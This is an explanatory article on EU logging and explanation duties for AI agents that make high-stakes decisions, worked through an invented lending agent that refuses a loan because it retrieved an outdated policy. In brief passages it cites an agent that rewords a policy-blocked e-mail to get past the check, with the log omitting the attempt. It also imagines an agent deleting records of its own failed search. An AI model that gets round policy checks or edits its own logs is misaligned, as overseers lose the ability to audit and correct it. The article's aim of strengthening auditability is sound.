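# Logging and explanation duties for autonomous AI agents in high-stakes decisions

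## Agents, logs and explanations

Logging and explanation duties are requirements to keep records of what an automated system did and to explain its results to the people affected. Statutes, courts, regulators and professional standards impose them on decisions such as refusing a loan, ranking job applicants, driving a car or changing software that customers depend on. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires automatic logs from systems in listed uses such as credit scoring. Many of these duties presuppose a fairly simple machine. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) notes that lenders traditionally explained a refusal by pointing to a human underwriter or re-running a fixed model.

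AI agents fit that picture badly. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searches, tool calls and messages, with little human direction between them. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) repeats an older, wider definition that covers anything computational that perceives its environment and acts to achieve goals. Today's agents mostly run on a large language model, a program that generates text and can also issue instructions to other software. An agent's results come from many successive actions, so anyone trying to explain a result has to find the action that mattered. This raises three questions: what the duties require of the people who build and use agents, how a chain of actions can meet them, and what the necessary records cost.

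### Basic terms

A step is one action by an agent and the result it receives, such as a search and the documents it returns. A decision chain is the ordered series of steps, by agents and people, that leads to an outcome for someone. For example, a chain can include both a database query and a loan officer's approval.

An event is a single occurrence that software records, such as a tool call, an approval or an error. A log is the automatic, time-ordered record of those events. A trace is a log of one agent run that links each event to the events that led to it, so a reader can work back from a letter to the document it was based on. The payload is the content an event refers to. For the event "Policy search, 14:02, one result", the payload is the text of the policy.

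Researchers define these terms to suit their purposes. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, defines a trace as a sequence of tool calls (c₁, c₂, …, cₖ), each consisting of a tool's name and the arguments the agent gave it, followed by a final written response. This is enough to compare an agent's choices across runs, but it omits what the tools returned, which an investigator would also need.

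Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how a system functioned at a given time. An explanation is an account of why an outcome occurred, in a form its recipient can understand and contest. One document rarely serves both purposes. Han points out that a trace good enough for a bank examiner may be useless to an applicant the bank rejected.

Accountability is the hardest of these terms to define. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the word had become a dustbin for good intentions and proposed a narrow definition. Under his definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is therefore not enough for accountability, because it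 does not oblige any particular body to examine the information. Keeping a log is also not enough if nobody has the power to demand it.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines accountability more technically, as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility if it did not. It uses "auditability" for the system property that makes this possible. Its definition of accountability leaves out consequences, which Bovens considers essential. The omission matters for automated decisions because an agent cannot pay a fine or lose a licence. The accountable actor has to be a person or a firm, and one purpose of a record is to identify that person or firm.

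### A lending agent with a hidden fault

In an invented example, a lender uses an agent to handle personal loan applications. One applicant earns €3,000 a month and owes €1,260 a month in debt payments. The agent handles this application in twelve steps.

| Step | Action | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the application | The completed form |
| 2 | Checks the applicant's identity | The identity document and the result of the check |
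| 3 | Fetches the credit file | The file as it stood that day |
| 4 | Extracts income from payslips | The payslips and the figure of €3,000 |
| 5 | Searches the lender's policy store | The search terms and the policy text that came back |
| 6 | Asks a second agent for a fraud check | The request and the data that went with it |
| 7 | Receives the fraud score | The score |
| 8 | Computes the ratio of debt to income | 1,260 ÷ 3,000 = 42% |
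| 9 | Searches for an exception | The search terms and an empty result |
| 10 | Drafts a decision | The draft refusal and its reason |
| 11 | Asks a human reviewer to approve it | The screen the reviewer saw, and the approval |
| 12 | Sends a refusal | The letter |

The policy from step 5 was out of date. It capped debt payments at 40% of income, but the lender had since raised the cap to 45%, so the applicant should have passed. Nobody noticed the error, so the reviewer saw a ratio above the 40% limit and approved the draft, and the letter stated that the reason was too much debt.

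Such a slip is easy to make under real lending policies. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) examines the corporate lending policy of Erste Bank in Austria, which has 90 numbered paragraphs, seven annexes and references to 38 other documents. The bank updates the policy regularly, and staff may depart from its rules under 16 predefined exceptions if they document them. In 11 real applications, Voboril's prototype checker found 11 of the 13 known exceptions, as well as some that staff had failed to mark.

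Search software makes the slip more likely because it typically converts texts into lists of numbers and returns the ones closest to the question. If a lender amends a policy from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions are almost equally close to any question about it, as *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains, and the search cannot tell them apart without information about dates. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded a revoked policy and its replacement into five memory systems, which store facts for agents between tasks. Two systems returned the revoked policy alongside the new one, one of them only after the researchers changed a setting. These two systems ranked the revoked policy higher every time. Agents then took the action that the current policy forbade in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43%. The systems had marked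 the old policy as revoked but gave the agents only the two texts, without the mark. When a filter held back revoked records, the agents took no wrong actions.

In those trials, unlike in the lending example, the old rule permitted something harmful. The mechanism is the same, though, and it doesn't only affect models that lack the correct information. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that outdated software documentation can cause a model to give wrong answers to questions it answers correctly without any documents.

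### Four questions to put to a record

Someone reading the file on this refusal may want to know what happened, who authorised it, why it happened, or whether it was allowed. A record that is excellent for answering one of these questions can be useless for another.

It is usually easiest to establish what happened. Twelve events logged in order are enough, provided the log keeps their payloads. Nian and colleagues describe the common failure, in which a log records that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action.

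Establishing authorisation requires a fuller record. The entry for step 11 identifies the reviewer who approved the refusal, but unless the payload includes the screen, it does not show what the reviewer could check. It also does not show who gave the agent access to credit files. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) therefore calls for a causal chain that starts with the human who delegated the task. Gaps in the middle of a run can be just as damaging. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent reads customer records and sends an e-mail, and the log shows both actions. The log omits an earlier e-mail that a policy check blocked, a second attempt with altered wording, and a human approval of that second attempt. An auditor who sees only the two logged actions cannot distinguish a clean run from one in which the agent worked around the policy.

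The letter to the applicant gives an accurate but incomplete reason. The agent did compare the ratio of 42% with a limit and find it too high, but only because it used a 40% cap from a withdrawn document. An explanation that mentioned only the ratio would leave the applicant trying to reduce debts that were never too large. The agent's reasoning text, the intermediate text a language model writes before it answers or acts, might provide a fuller explanation, but experiments cast doubt on whether such text is faithful, meaning that it gives the reasons that actually produced the action.

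Whether the refusal was allowed depends on which policy was in force that day, a fact outside the run. If the log holds the version number of the policy from step 5, a checker can compare it with the lender's register and find the fault in seconds. Without that number, the checker cannot settle the question. Nian and colleagues prove this formally. Checking a rule against a record has three possible results: comply, violate and undecidable. If a rule needs a certain field, and that field is missing from every step that bears on the rule, the result is always undecidable, however many events the log contains. One missing column in a lender's log could therefore make it impossible to check any of the past year's refusals on this point.

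Other authors draw different distinctions. Nian and colleagues also ask whether the evidence is trustworthy, and *Right to History* (2026) distinguishes knowing what an agent did from being able to prove it to an outsider. Han separates explaining a decision from reproducing it. A bank might have a faithful explanation of a mortgage refusal but lack the stored data to run the case again. It might also reproduce a money-laundering check exactly without knowing why the system escalated the case.

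### Why a chain is harder to account for than a prediction

A chain of agent steps has more places where things can go wrong than a single statistical model that produces a credit score, and an early error can affect later steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs from public collections. At the median, the fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and another 67% of the run passed before it became visible. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and in 37 of the 88 that could be compared with human labels, it placed the origin of the error earlier than the step the labellers had marked as decisive. Some of that gap arises because the labellers were looking for the step whose correction would have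 saved the run, but it still means that more than one step can reasonably be called "the step that went wrong".

In the lending agent's case, the fault lies in an earlier search that ran without any error message. An investigator who starts from the letter will find that the income figure and the arithmetic are right and that the draft follows from both.

Information also disappears between steps. Han describes a chain in which one agent collects an applicant's data, a second summarises the risk and a third decides. If the summary omits an important fact about income, the third agent can give a sensible-sounding reason that has lost its connection to the application. For a chain where each stage sees only the output of the one before, Han states the limit as

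I(C; Y) ≤ η₂ · η₃ · … · η_N · I(C; S₁).

Here C is the original case, S₁ the output of the first stage and Y the final action. I measures how much information one variable gives about another, and each η, a number between 0 and 1, is the largest share of that information that can survive a stage. With five further stages at 0.8 each, at most a third of the information survives. The lending agent is not a pure relay, because it can look back at the credit file while drafting. Step 7 is close to a pure relay, because only a single score arrives, whatever the second agent found.

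Han derives from this that the record must hold at least as much information as remains unknown about the process once the outcome is known. Han acknowledges that meeting this minimum doesn't guarantee a useful record, because a lender could fill it with irrelevant data.

If an outside company operates the second agent, the lender's log contains a request and a score, but the reasons for the score are in someone else's log or in no log at all. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service. The log records that the second agent made the call, but not who started it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would make whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the records coherent across organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent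 Systems* (2026) suggests assigning accountability to particular roles in advance, so that it does not depend on finding one decisive culprit afterwards.

A credit bureau may update the file between step 3 and step 12, and the lender may change its policy or the supplier may replace the model between the refusal and the complaint. Han ran 32 constructed financial cases on four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus spanning 185 days. The usual verdict in every case stayed the same through the second release, but later matched the original in only 29 of the 32. Han also refitted a simple credit model with more data, without changing its code or thresholds. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but 23 of 1,937 decisions did. One applicant's risk score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, crossing the 0.55 threshold that separates referral from refusal. Someone who re-ran that case on the newer model would wrongly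 conclude that the applicant had been referred for review.

An agent may act differently on a second run even if nothing has changed. Yagubyan gave six models 19 office tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools the models called scored 0.87 and the arguments they passed scored 0.69. Most of the variation in arguments was harmless in those tasks, but it might not be for the lending agent, because a slightly different search at step 5 could bring up the other version of the policy. Newer models vary too. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), two runs on identical data reached different conclusions 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on the model.

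Replaying a recorded case, either unchanged or with one fact altered, therefore gives weaker evidence about an agent than about a fixed formula. Even a perfect match between the replay and the record can mislead. In one of Han's tests, a small language model with randomness switched off reproduced its full record for all 32 real credit applications every time. But it had approved all 32, including 12 that the earlier credit model had refused.

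## The European Union's duty to log high-risk systems

Re-running an agent gives only weak evidence of what it did the first time, so an investigator depends heavily on the log of the original run. The EU's AI Act requires such logs for high-risk systems. These include AI used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The leasing federation Leaseurope notes that Annex III also covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness, so it covers the lending agent. Annex III does not cover algorithmic trading, so according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) the duty may not apply directly to a trading agent.

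*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a system in a listed field may be exempt from high-risk classification if it does not materially influence decisions. The lender could argue that its agent qualifies because a person approves every refusal at step 11, but what that person sees depends on which policy the agent found. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, a guide by a developer of logging software, describes the exemption as hard to claim for any agent that calls tools and acts on the results.

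### What Article 12 requires

The logging duty itself is short. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. This is a requirement about design, and it falls on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Notes that staff write up afterwards do not satisfy it, because the recording has to be automatic. The system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

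- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- post-market monitoring, in which the provider follows how the system performs after release
- monitoring by the deployer, the business or public body that uses the system under its own authority

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for when it first showed that the system met the Act's requirements, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The logs must give a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", but Article 12 does not define how to measure that level.

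The Act's preamble adds little about the contents of a log. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) uses Recital 71 to interpret Article 12. The recital says that records make it possible to trace a system, verify that it complies with the law and monitor it in use. It describes the technical documentation in some detail, from algorithms and data to training and testing. Its only statement about logs repeats Article 12's requirement that the system be able to record events automatically.

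Only remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database, have a list of minimum fields. Their logs must include:

- the start and end date and time of each use
- the reference database against which the system checked its input
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

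These fields would suit a lender fairly well. The lending agent checks an application against a policy store much as a face recognition system checks an image against a database, and the reviewer at step 11 verifies the result. But the legislators did not extend the list to credit, so omitting one of these fields from a lender's log does not in itself breach Article 12.

### Who keeps the logs and who can see them

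Two further articles cover log storage. Article 19, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Paragraph 6 of Article 26, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, applies the same rule to deployers. A financial institution in either role must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

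If a software company sells the lending agent to the lender, the duties divide as follows.

| Duty | Software company (provider) | Lender (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Building in automatic logging | Yes | No |
| Keeping logs | Logs under its control, for at least six months | Logs under its control, with its financial services documentation |
| Monitoring | Follows performance after release | Monitors use under the provider's instructions; meeting financial governance rules counts as doing so |
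| Responding to a suspected risk | Receives the lender's report | Informs the provider and the authority, and suspends use |
| Informing applicants | No | Tells them that it uses a high-risk system |
| Helping authorities | Gives access to logs under its control | Cooperates with any action they take |

A lender that builds an agent for its own use has the duties of both a provider and a deployer, because the Act's definition of a provider includes anyone who puts a system into service under their own name.

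If the agent runs on the software company's servers, the company may hold nearly all the records and the lender little more than the letters it sent. Perhaps neither has the reasons for the fraud score. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a general obstacle to complying with Article 12, because no single log captures the whole decision when several agents contribute to it. The paper proposes a protocol for traces that run between agents, but the protocol still lacks a formal specification.

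The Act offers a partial remedy through contracts. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, tools and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Such an agreement could cover the fraud agent's logs, though Article 25(4) does not mention logs. The requirement exempts free and open-source tools other than general-purpose AI models. Because it binds the provider, it may not help if the lender connected the fraud service itself.

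Under Article 21 of the EU AI Act, *Cooperation with competent authorities*, a provider must give an authority access to logs under its control if the authority makes a reasoned request. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that enforce discrimination law, can request documentation through the market surveillance authority. If one company develops both the agent and its underlying model, the EU's AI Office supervises that company, while national authorities supervise the lender that bought the agent. An investigation of a single loan refusal could then involve two authorities, each with access to part of the record.

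None of these provisions gives the applicant access to the log. Article 86 creates a separate right to an explanation.

Deployers may struggle to show that they have kept the required logs. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that those policies cover the relevant AI systems. A lender with a general rule to keep business records for years could still lose an agent's logs if they are stored in a monitoring tool that deletes data after 30 days.

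### Why the duty starts in December 2027

These rules were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but six days before that date an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. For AI built into regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley.

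EU legislators explain in the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise compliance. Without standards, companies would have had to interpret provisions such as Article 12 on their own, at a higher cost than the legislators had expected. Danish Standards, which runs the secretariat of the European committee writing the AI standards, gives a similar account in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

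The European Commission originally proposed that the rules apply only once the standards were available, or by 2 December 2027 at the latest. The final law sets fixed dates, so the logging duty will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished. The Commission must also publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duty begins.

A system already on the market on the relevant date will be exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies by type and model, so a software company that sold one copy of its lending agent in November 2027 could go on selling the same design without meeting the logging requirements. Replacing the agent's underlying language model might end the exemption if the replacement counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply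 by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The amendment also adds the word "agentic" to the Act, in a new annex of codes for organisations that check whether AI systems comply. One code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". The code does not change the logging rules, which still do not distinguish an agent from a credit-scoring formula.

### The draft standards

A harmonised standard is a technical document that companies can choose to follow to show that they meet an EU law. Once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company which follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) is preparing two such documents for logging. *Artificial intelligence* is the draft European edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, and *AI trustworthinessframework* (prEN 18229-1) is written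 specifically for the AI Act.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes a deliberate division of labour between the international and European standards. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers the engineering, including what a log entry contains, what should trigger one, and how to store it. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects that engineering to the law. It groups events under the purposes in Article 12 and refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for technical support. An annex maps its clauses to the Act.

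Neither European text is final. In June 2026, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had become a final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment. The *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards institute, already cites the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still labels the European edition a final draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* page lists the international text as a final draft too. CEN's catalogue lists publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. Even if CEN keeps to that schedule, companies will have only about six months to apply the standards before the duty begins.

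#### What counts as an event

prEN 18229-1 defines an event very broadly, as any change of state or circumstances over time. An expected change that fails to occur also counts. Under this definition, the lending agent's fault was an event before the agent even started: the lender raised its cap to 45%, and the search should have begun to return the new policy but did not.

The draft's examples, which include temperature readings, switches, processor use and prediction accuracy, come mostly from older kinds of system. Tool calls and requests to other agents fit the definition because they change the state of the system, but an engineer has to infer this. DIN's contents list for the draft includes a summary table of events to log, so the finished standard may be more specific.

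The broad definition does not require anyone to log every event. Under the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, the provider decides which events to detect and log based on risk, and must justify its criteria in the technical documentation. The drafters concede that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, so prEN 18229-1 has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log.

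The international draft also lists events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, shows that much of the required information concerns errors, including error codes, severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. This is useful when software crashes, but the lending agent's faulty search raised no error. A log built mainly around these triggers would record the application and the refusal but could miss the search that connected them.

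#### What traceability means

prEN 18229-1 also supplies the definition of traceability that Article 12 lacks. Traceability means that someone can reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

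This definition is narrower than the word's ordinary meaning. It concerns whether the product worked as supplied, so a log could satisfy it without showing why an applicant received a particular answer. It also lists only authorities and providers as verifiers, not the applicant.

#### How the record depends on the harm

Under prEN 18229-1, the provider sets the level of traceability by examining the hazardous situations it has identified, which are circumstances that expose people to a possible source of harm. Harm includes injury and interference with fundamental rights. Such interference can be economic, and it counts as harm even if the person affected is unaware of it.

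If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause, which could take much longer than the Act's six-month minimum. Suppose the lender refuses the application on 10 January and an internal audit finds the outdated policy in November. A log kept for only six months would have been deleted in July. If the applicant lost a home purchase because of the refusal, the harm might count as irreversible, and the draft would require the log to last until the audit. For an ordinary loan that the lender could still grant in November, six months might be enough under the Act, although financial services law may require the lender to keep the log longer.

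The provider has considerable discretion here. CEN's companion draft, *AI Risk Management*, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Two companies selling similar lending agents could therefore reach different conclusions about the same hazard and keep different records while both following the standards.

### What vendors read into Article 12

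Companies that sell logging products and compliance advice often describe the AI Act as stricter than its text. Jintellar's *EU AI Act*, a guide for financial firms, lists "tamper-evident records" among the Act's requirements. Tamper-evident means that later changes can be detected, though not prevented. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which is not a vendor publication, discusses Article 12 and then describes regulators as converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a decision chain. Of these properties, Article 12 explicitly requires only automatic recording.

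Article 12 does not mention millisecond timestamps, cryptographic signatures or storage that the agent cannot reach. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the Act prescribes outcomes rather than technical designs. However, the paper slightly overstates the law when it treats reconstructing an agent's chain of authorisation as a legal obligation for high-risk systems. The Act requires a level of traceability suited to the system's purpose, which will sometimes include that chain, but Article 12 does not mention it.

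Vendors can reasonably reply that a law may require a feature it does not name if the law's purposes cannot be achieved without it. Help Net Security's guide makes this argument. It acknowledges that Article 12 contains no requirement for tamper-proof logs, but describes a case in which a regulator asks, six months after the event, for proof that nobody altered them. If someone could have changed the logs undetected, the guide argues, they have no value as evidence. It recommends signing each of the agent's actions with a key the agent does not hold, linking each signature to the previous one and storing the results where the agent cannot reach them. The guide's author is developing a product that does this, but the argument still deserves consideration, and it is stronger for some features than for others.

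The argument from Article 12's purposes is strongest for keeping the log away from the agent. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* classes any record that an agent can rewrite afterwards as self-report, however detailed it is. If a lending agent could edit the folder that held its own log, it might delete the record of a failed search while tidying up. The log would then be missing the kind of event that could reveal a risk, and an authority could not use it to verify how the system had functioned. For an agent with this kind of access, Article 12's purposes seem to imply some separation. But ordinary access controls could provide it, and an agent that can only read credit files and send letters cannot alter the log anyway. ISO/IEC 24970 allows the logging component to be inside or outside the AI system.

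The case for compulsory signatures is weaker. Signatures mainly address the suspicion that a company has changed its own records, which can be dealt with in other ways. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites a US rule requiring broker-dealers to keep electronic records either on storage that cannot be overwritten or with an audit trail that lets the firm recreate an altered original. The rule shows how explicit regulators can be when they want this protection, and Article 12 contains nothing similar.

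An alterable log still has value when it can be checked against other records, so calling it worthless is also an exaggeration. In the lending case, an investigator could compare the lender's log with the credit bureau's own record of the request at step 3 and with the applicant's letter. Even a perfectly signed log would not comply if it omitted every event relevant to risk. Help Net Security suggests otherwise when it says that any system built on its principles will satisfy the aim of Article 12.

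Millisecond timestamps have the least support. To understand the refusal, an investigator needs the date and the order of the steps, but not the time to the second. A trading system that places thousands of orders a minute would need more precise timestamps. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 allows for this difference by recommending a precision appropriate to the event, and it requires the provider to justify its choice.

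The standards could still add some of what vendors describe. ISO/IEC 24970 requires organisations to identify what they need to protect the integrity of their logs, and prEN 18229-1 has a clause on log protection. But the standards are voluntary, so a company could comply another way. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* identifies a gap that may matter more for agents: neither the Act nor the US broker-dealer rule settles whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, the documents it retrieved, changes to its memory or its reasoning text.

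### Applying the rules to the lending agent

The Act does not assign events to purposes, but a provider could reasonably do so for the twelve steps like this.

| Steps | Event | Purposes it could serve |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The application arrives and the identity check succeeds or fails | Deployer monitoring |
| 3–4 | The agent fetches the credit file and extracts income | Identifying risk, post-market monitoring |
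| 5 and 9 | The agent searches for the policy and for an exception | Identifying risk, deployer monitoring |
| 6–7 | The agent sends data to a second agent and receives a score | Identifying risk, post-market monitoring |
| 8 and 10 | The agent computes the ratio and drafts a refusal | Post-market monitoring |
| 11 | The reviewer approves the draft | Deployer monitoring |
| 12 | The agent sends the letter | Post-market monitoring, deployer monitoring |

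Every step serves at least one purpose, so the purposes barely narrow down what to record. To spot a substantial modification, the provider also has to know when someone replaced the language model, added a tool or changed the agent's instructions. These changes happen between runs, so a log limited to the twelve steps would miss them.

Recording step 11 does not show that the human review was any good. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that keeping a log is a separate duty from Article 14's requirement that people can effectively oversee the system. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and still be useless as evidence of oversight. A log that omitted the screen the reviewer saw at step 11 would have this weakness.

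On the present text, a compliant log could probably omit the policy version used at step 5. Article 12 sets no minimum fields for credit systems. Traceability, as prEN 18229-1 defines it, depends on whether the agent worked as the provider supplied it. In this case it did. It searched the lender's policy store, applied the text it found and asked a person to approve the result. A log could show this by recording those actions and the agent's version number, without recording which version of the policy the agent had read.

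*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets the record-keeping duty more broadly, to include documentation of model versions and dataset history. It cites Article 18 for the duty to keep logs, which is in Article 19, and bases its version-control requirement on an international management standard. Even under this interpretation, the requirement covers versions of the AI system and its data. A lender's credit policy is a business document that staff can change without touching the model, so it is unclear whether it would fall into either category.

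A better argument for including the policy version is that the Act defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce its output, which describes the policy text exactly. Under Article 26(4), a deployer that controls the input data must ensure that it is relevant to the system's purpose. A withdrawn policy is not relevant to a current application, and the lender can hardly check this if the log does not show which policy the agent used. The provider also has to consider the risk of outdated documents, a well-known hazard for agents that search. One stale policy can affect hundreds of applicants before anyone notices, and if it affects some groups more than others, it may also interfere with their right not to suffer discrimination. Under the draft standards, a provider would have good reason to log the policy version if it had identified this hazard, but might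 not log it otherwise.

The log needs either the version number of the policy the agent read or the retrieved text. The date of the refusal isn't enough, because an investigator could use it to look up which policy should have applied, but not which one the agent actually read. The version number takes up only a few characters, and a lender that buys an agent can ask for it in the contract. The Commission could also settle the matter for everyone in the guidelines that the Act directs it to issue on applying Article 12.

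## The right to an explanation after the Dun and Bradstreet Austria judgment

The AI Act's logging rules serve companies and authorities, so an applicant who wants to know why a lender refused a loan must rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in its preamble, which is not binding. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) does give people this right.

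### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the judgment calls CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her a poor risk.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had. It had sent her a score and a statement that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not tell from this how the score had been produced.

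That ruling was final, but Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It also included the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the other information.

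The Vienna court wanted a check because the score that Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK showed very good credit standing, although the company had actually assessed her as unable to pay €10 a month. The company had apparently explained a score that played no part in the refusal.

### What the Court required

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the result. This duty applies even if the system is complicated. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must understand how the system used the data.

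The Court based this standard on the explanation's purpose. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, and they can hardly do so without knowing the reasons. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes the ability to contest a decision as central to Article 22. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) repeats a warning by the legal scholars Edwards and Veale that an explanation can correctly state which factors counted and still fail if it gives the person no way to challenge the decision or get a mistake corrected.

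A formula or a detailed description of every step in the decision is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that telling CK how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but left that for the Vienna court to decide.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list. On the contradictory scores, it held that CK could obtain her actual credit profile, because data that a company generates about a person is also personal data. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it had produced the profile and why the profile differed from the score it had sent her.

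### Why a complete log is not an explanation

If the lender sent the applicant the log of all twelve steps, it would give the kind of detailed description that the Court found insufficient. The applicant would receive search terms, a credit file, a fraud score and several drafts, and would have to work out that one line in step 5 mattered.

But without the log, the lender would struggle to explain what was "actually applied". Suppose it replies from its policy manual that it refuses applicants whose debt payments exceed 45% of their income. That answer is short and clear, and it accurately describes the official rule, but it is false as an account of this refusal because the agent used a 40% limit, which only the record of step 5 shows. Dun & Bradstreet's answer to CK seems to have had the same defect.

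The judgment gives a firmer legal basis for recording the policy version than Article 12 of the AI Act does. It does not require logging, but a lender cannot state the principle it actually applied without knowing which limit its agent used. Article 15 of the GDPR sets no deadline for requests, so one may arrive after the lender has deleted a log it kept for only six months.

The applicant can also request a copy of their personal data, which would include the credit file, the income figure and probably the fraud score, all of which the log may hold. It would not include the policy text, because that contains nothing about the applicant. In this case, only the explanation would reveal the faulty document.

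### How courts weigh trade secrets

A lender may not want to reveal its lending limits, and a fraud detection company will be even less willing to reveal what raises a score. Austrian law generally excluded access when it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted.

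This partly solves the problem of checking whether an explanation is true. CK has no general right to the data she would need to recalculate her score, but an authority can examine the material and compare it with what the company told her. If an AI agent made the decision, that material would include the agent's log.

National courts had already moved towards a compromise. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that they generally let people learn the categories of data and the main factors behind a result, but not the source code or exact parameters. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advises companies to prepare a simple explanation in advance, which may spare them from disclosing anything technical. This is sensible advice for the 40% limit, which a lender can state in one sentence. The lender would struggle to explain the refusal without mentioning the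 limit, and could hardly claim that the limit still needed protection after withdrawing it.

### When one step counts as a decision

The Court's standard applies to automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) breaks that article into four conditions: there is a decision, it rests solely on data processing, the processing is automated, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Refusing a loan meets the last condition, since the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The lender would argue that the refusal did not rest solely on data processing, because an employee approved it at step 11.

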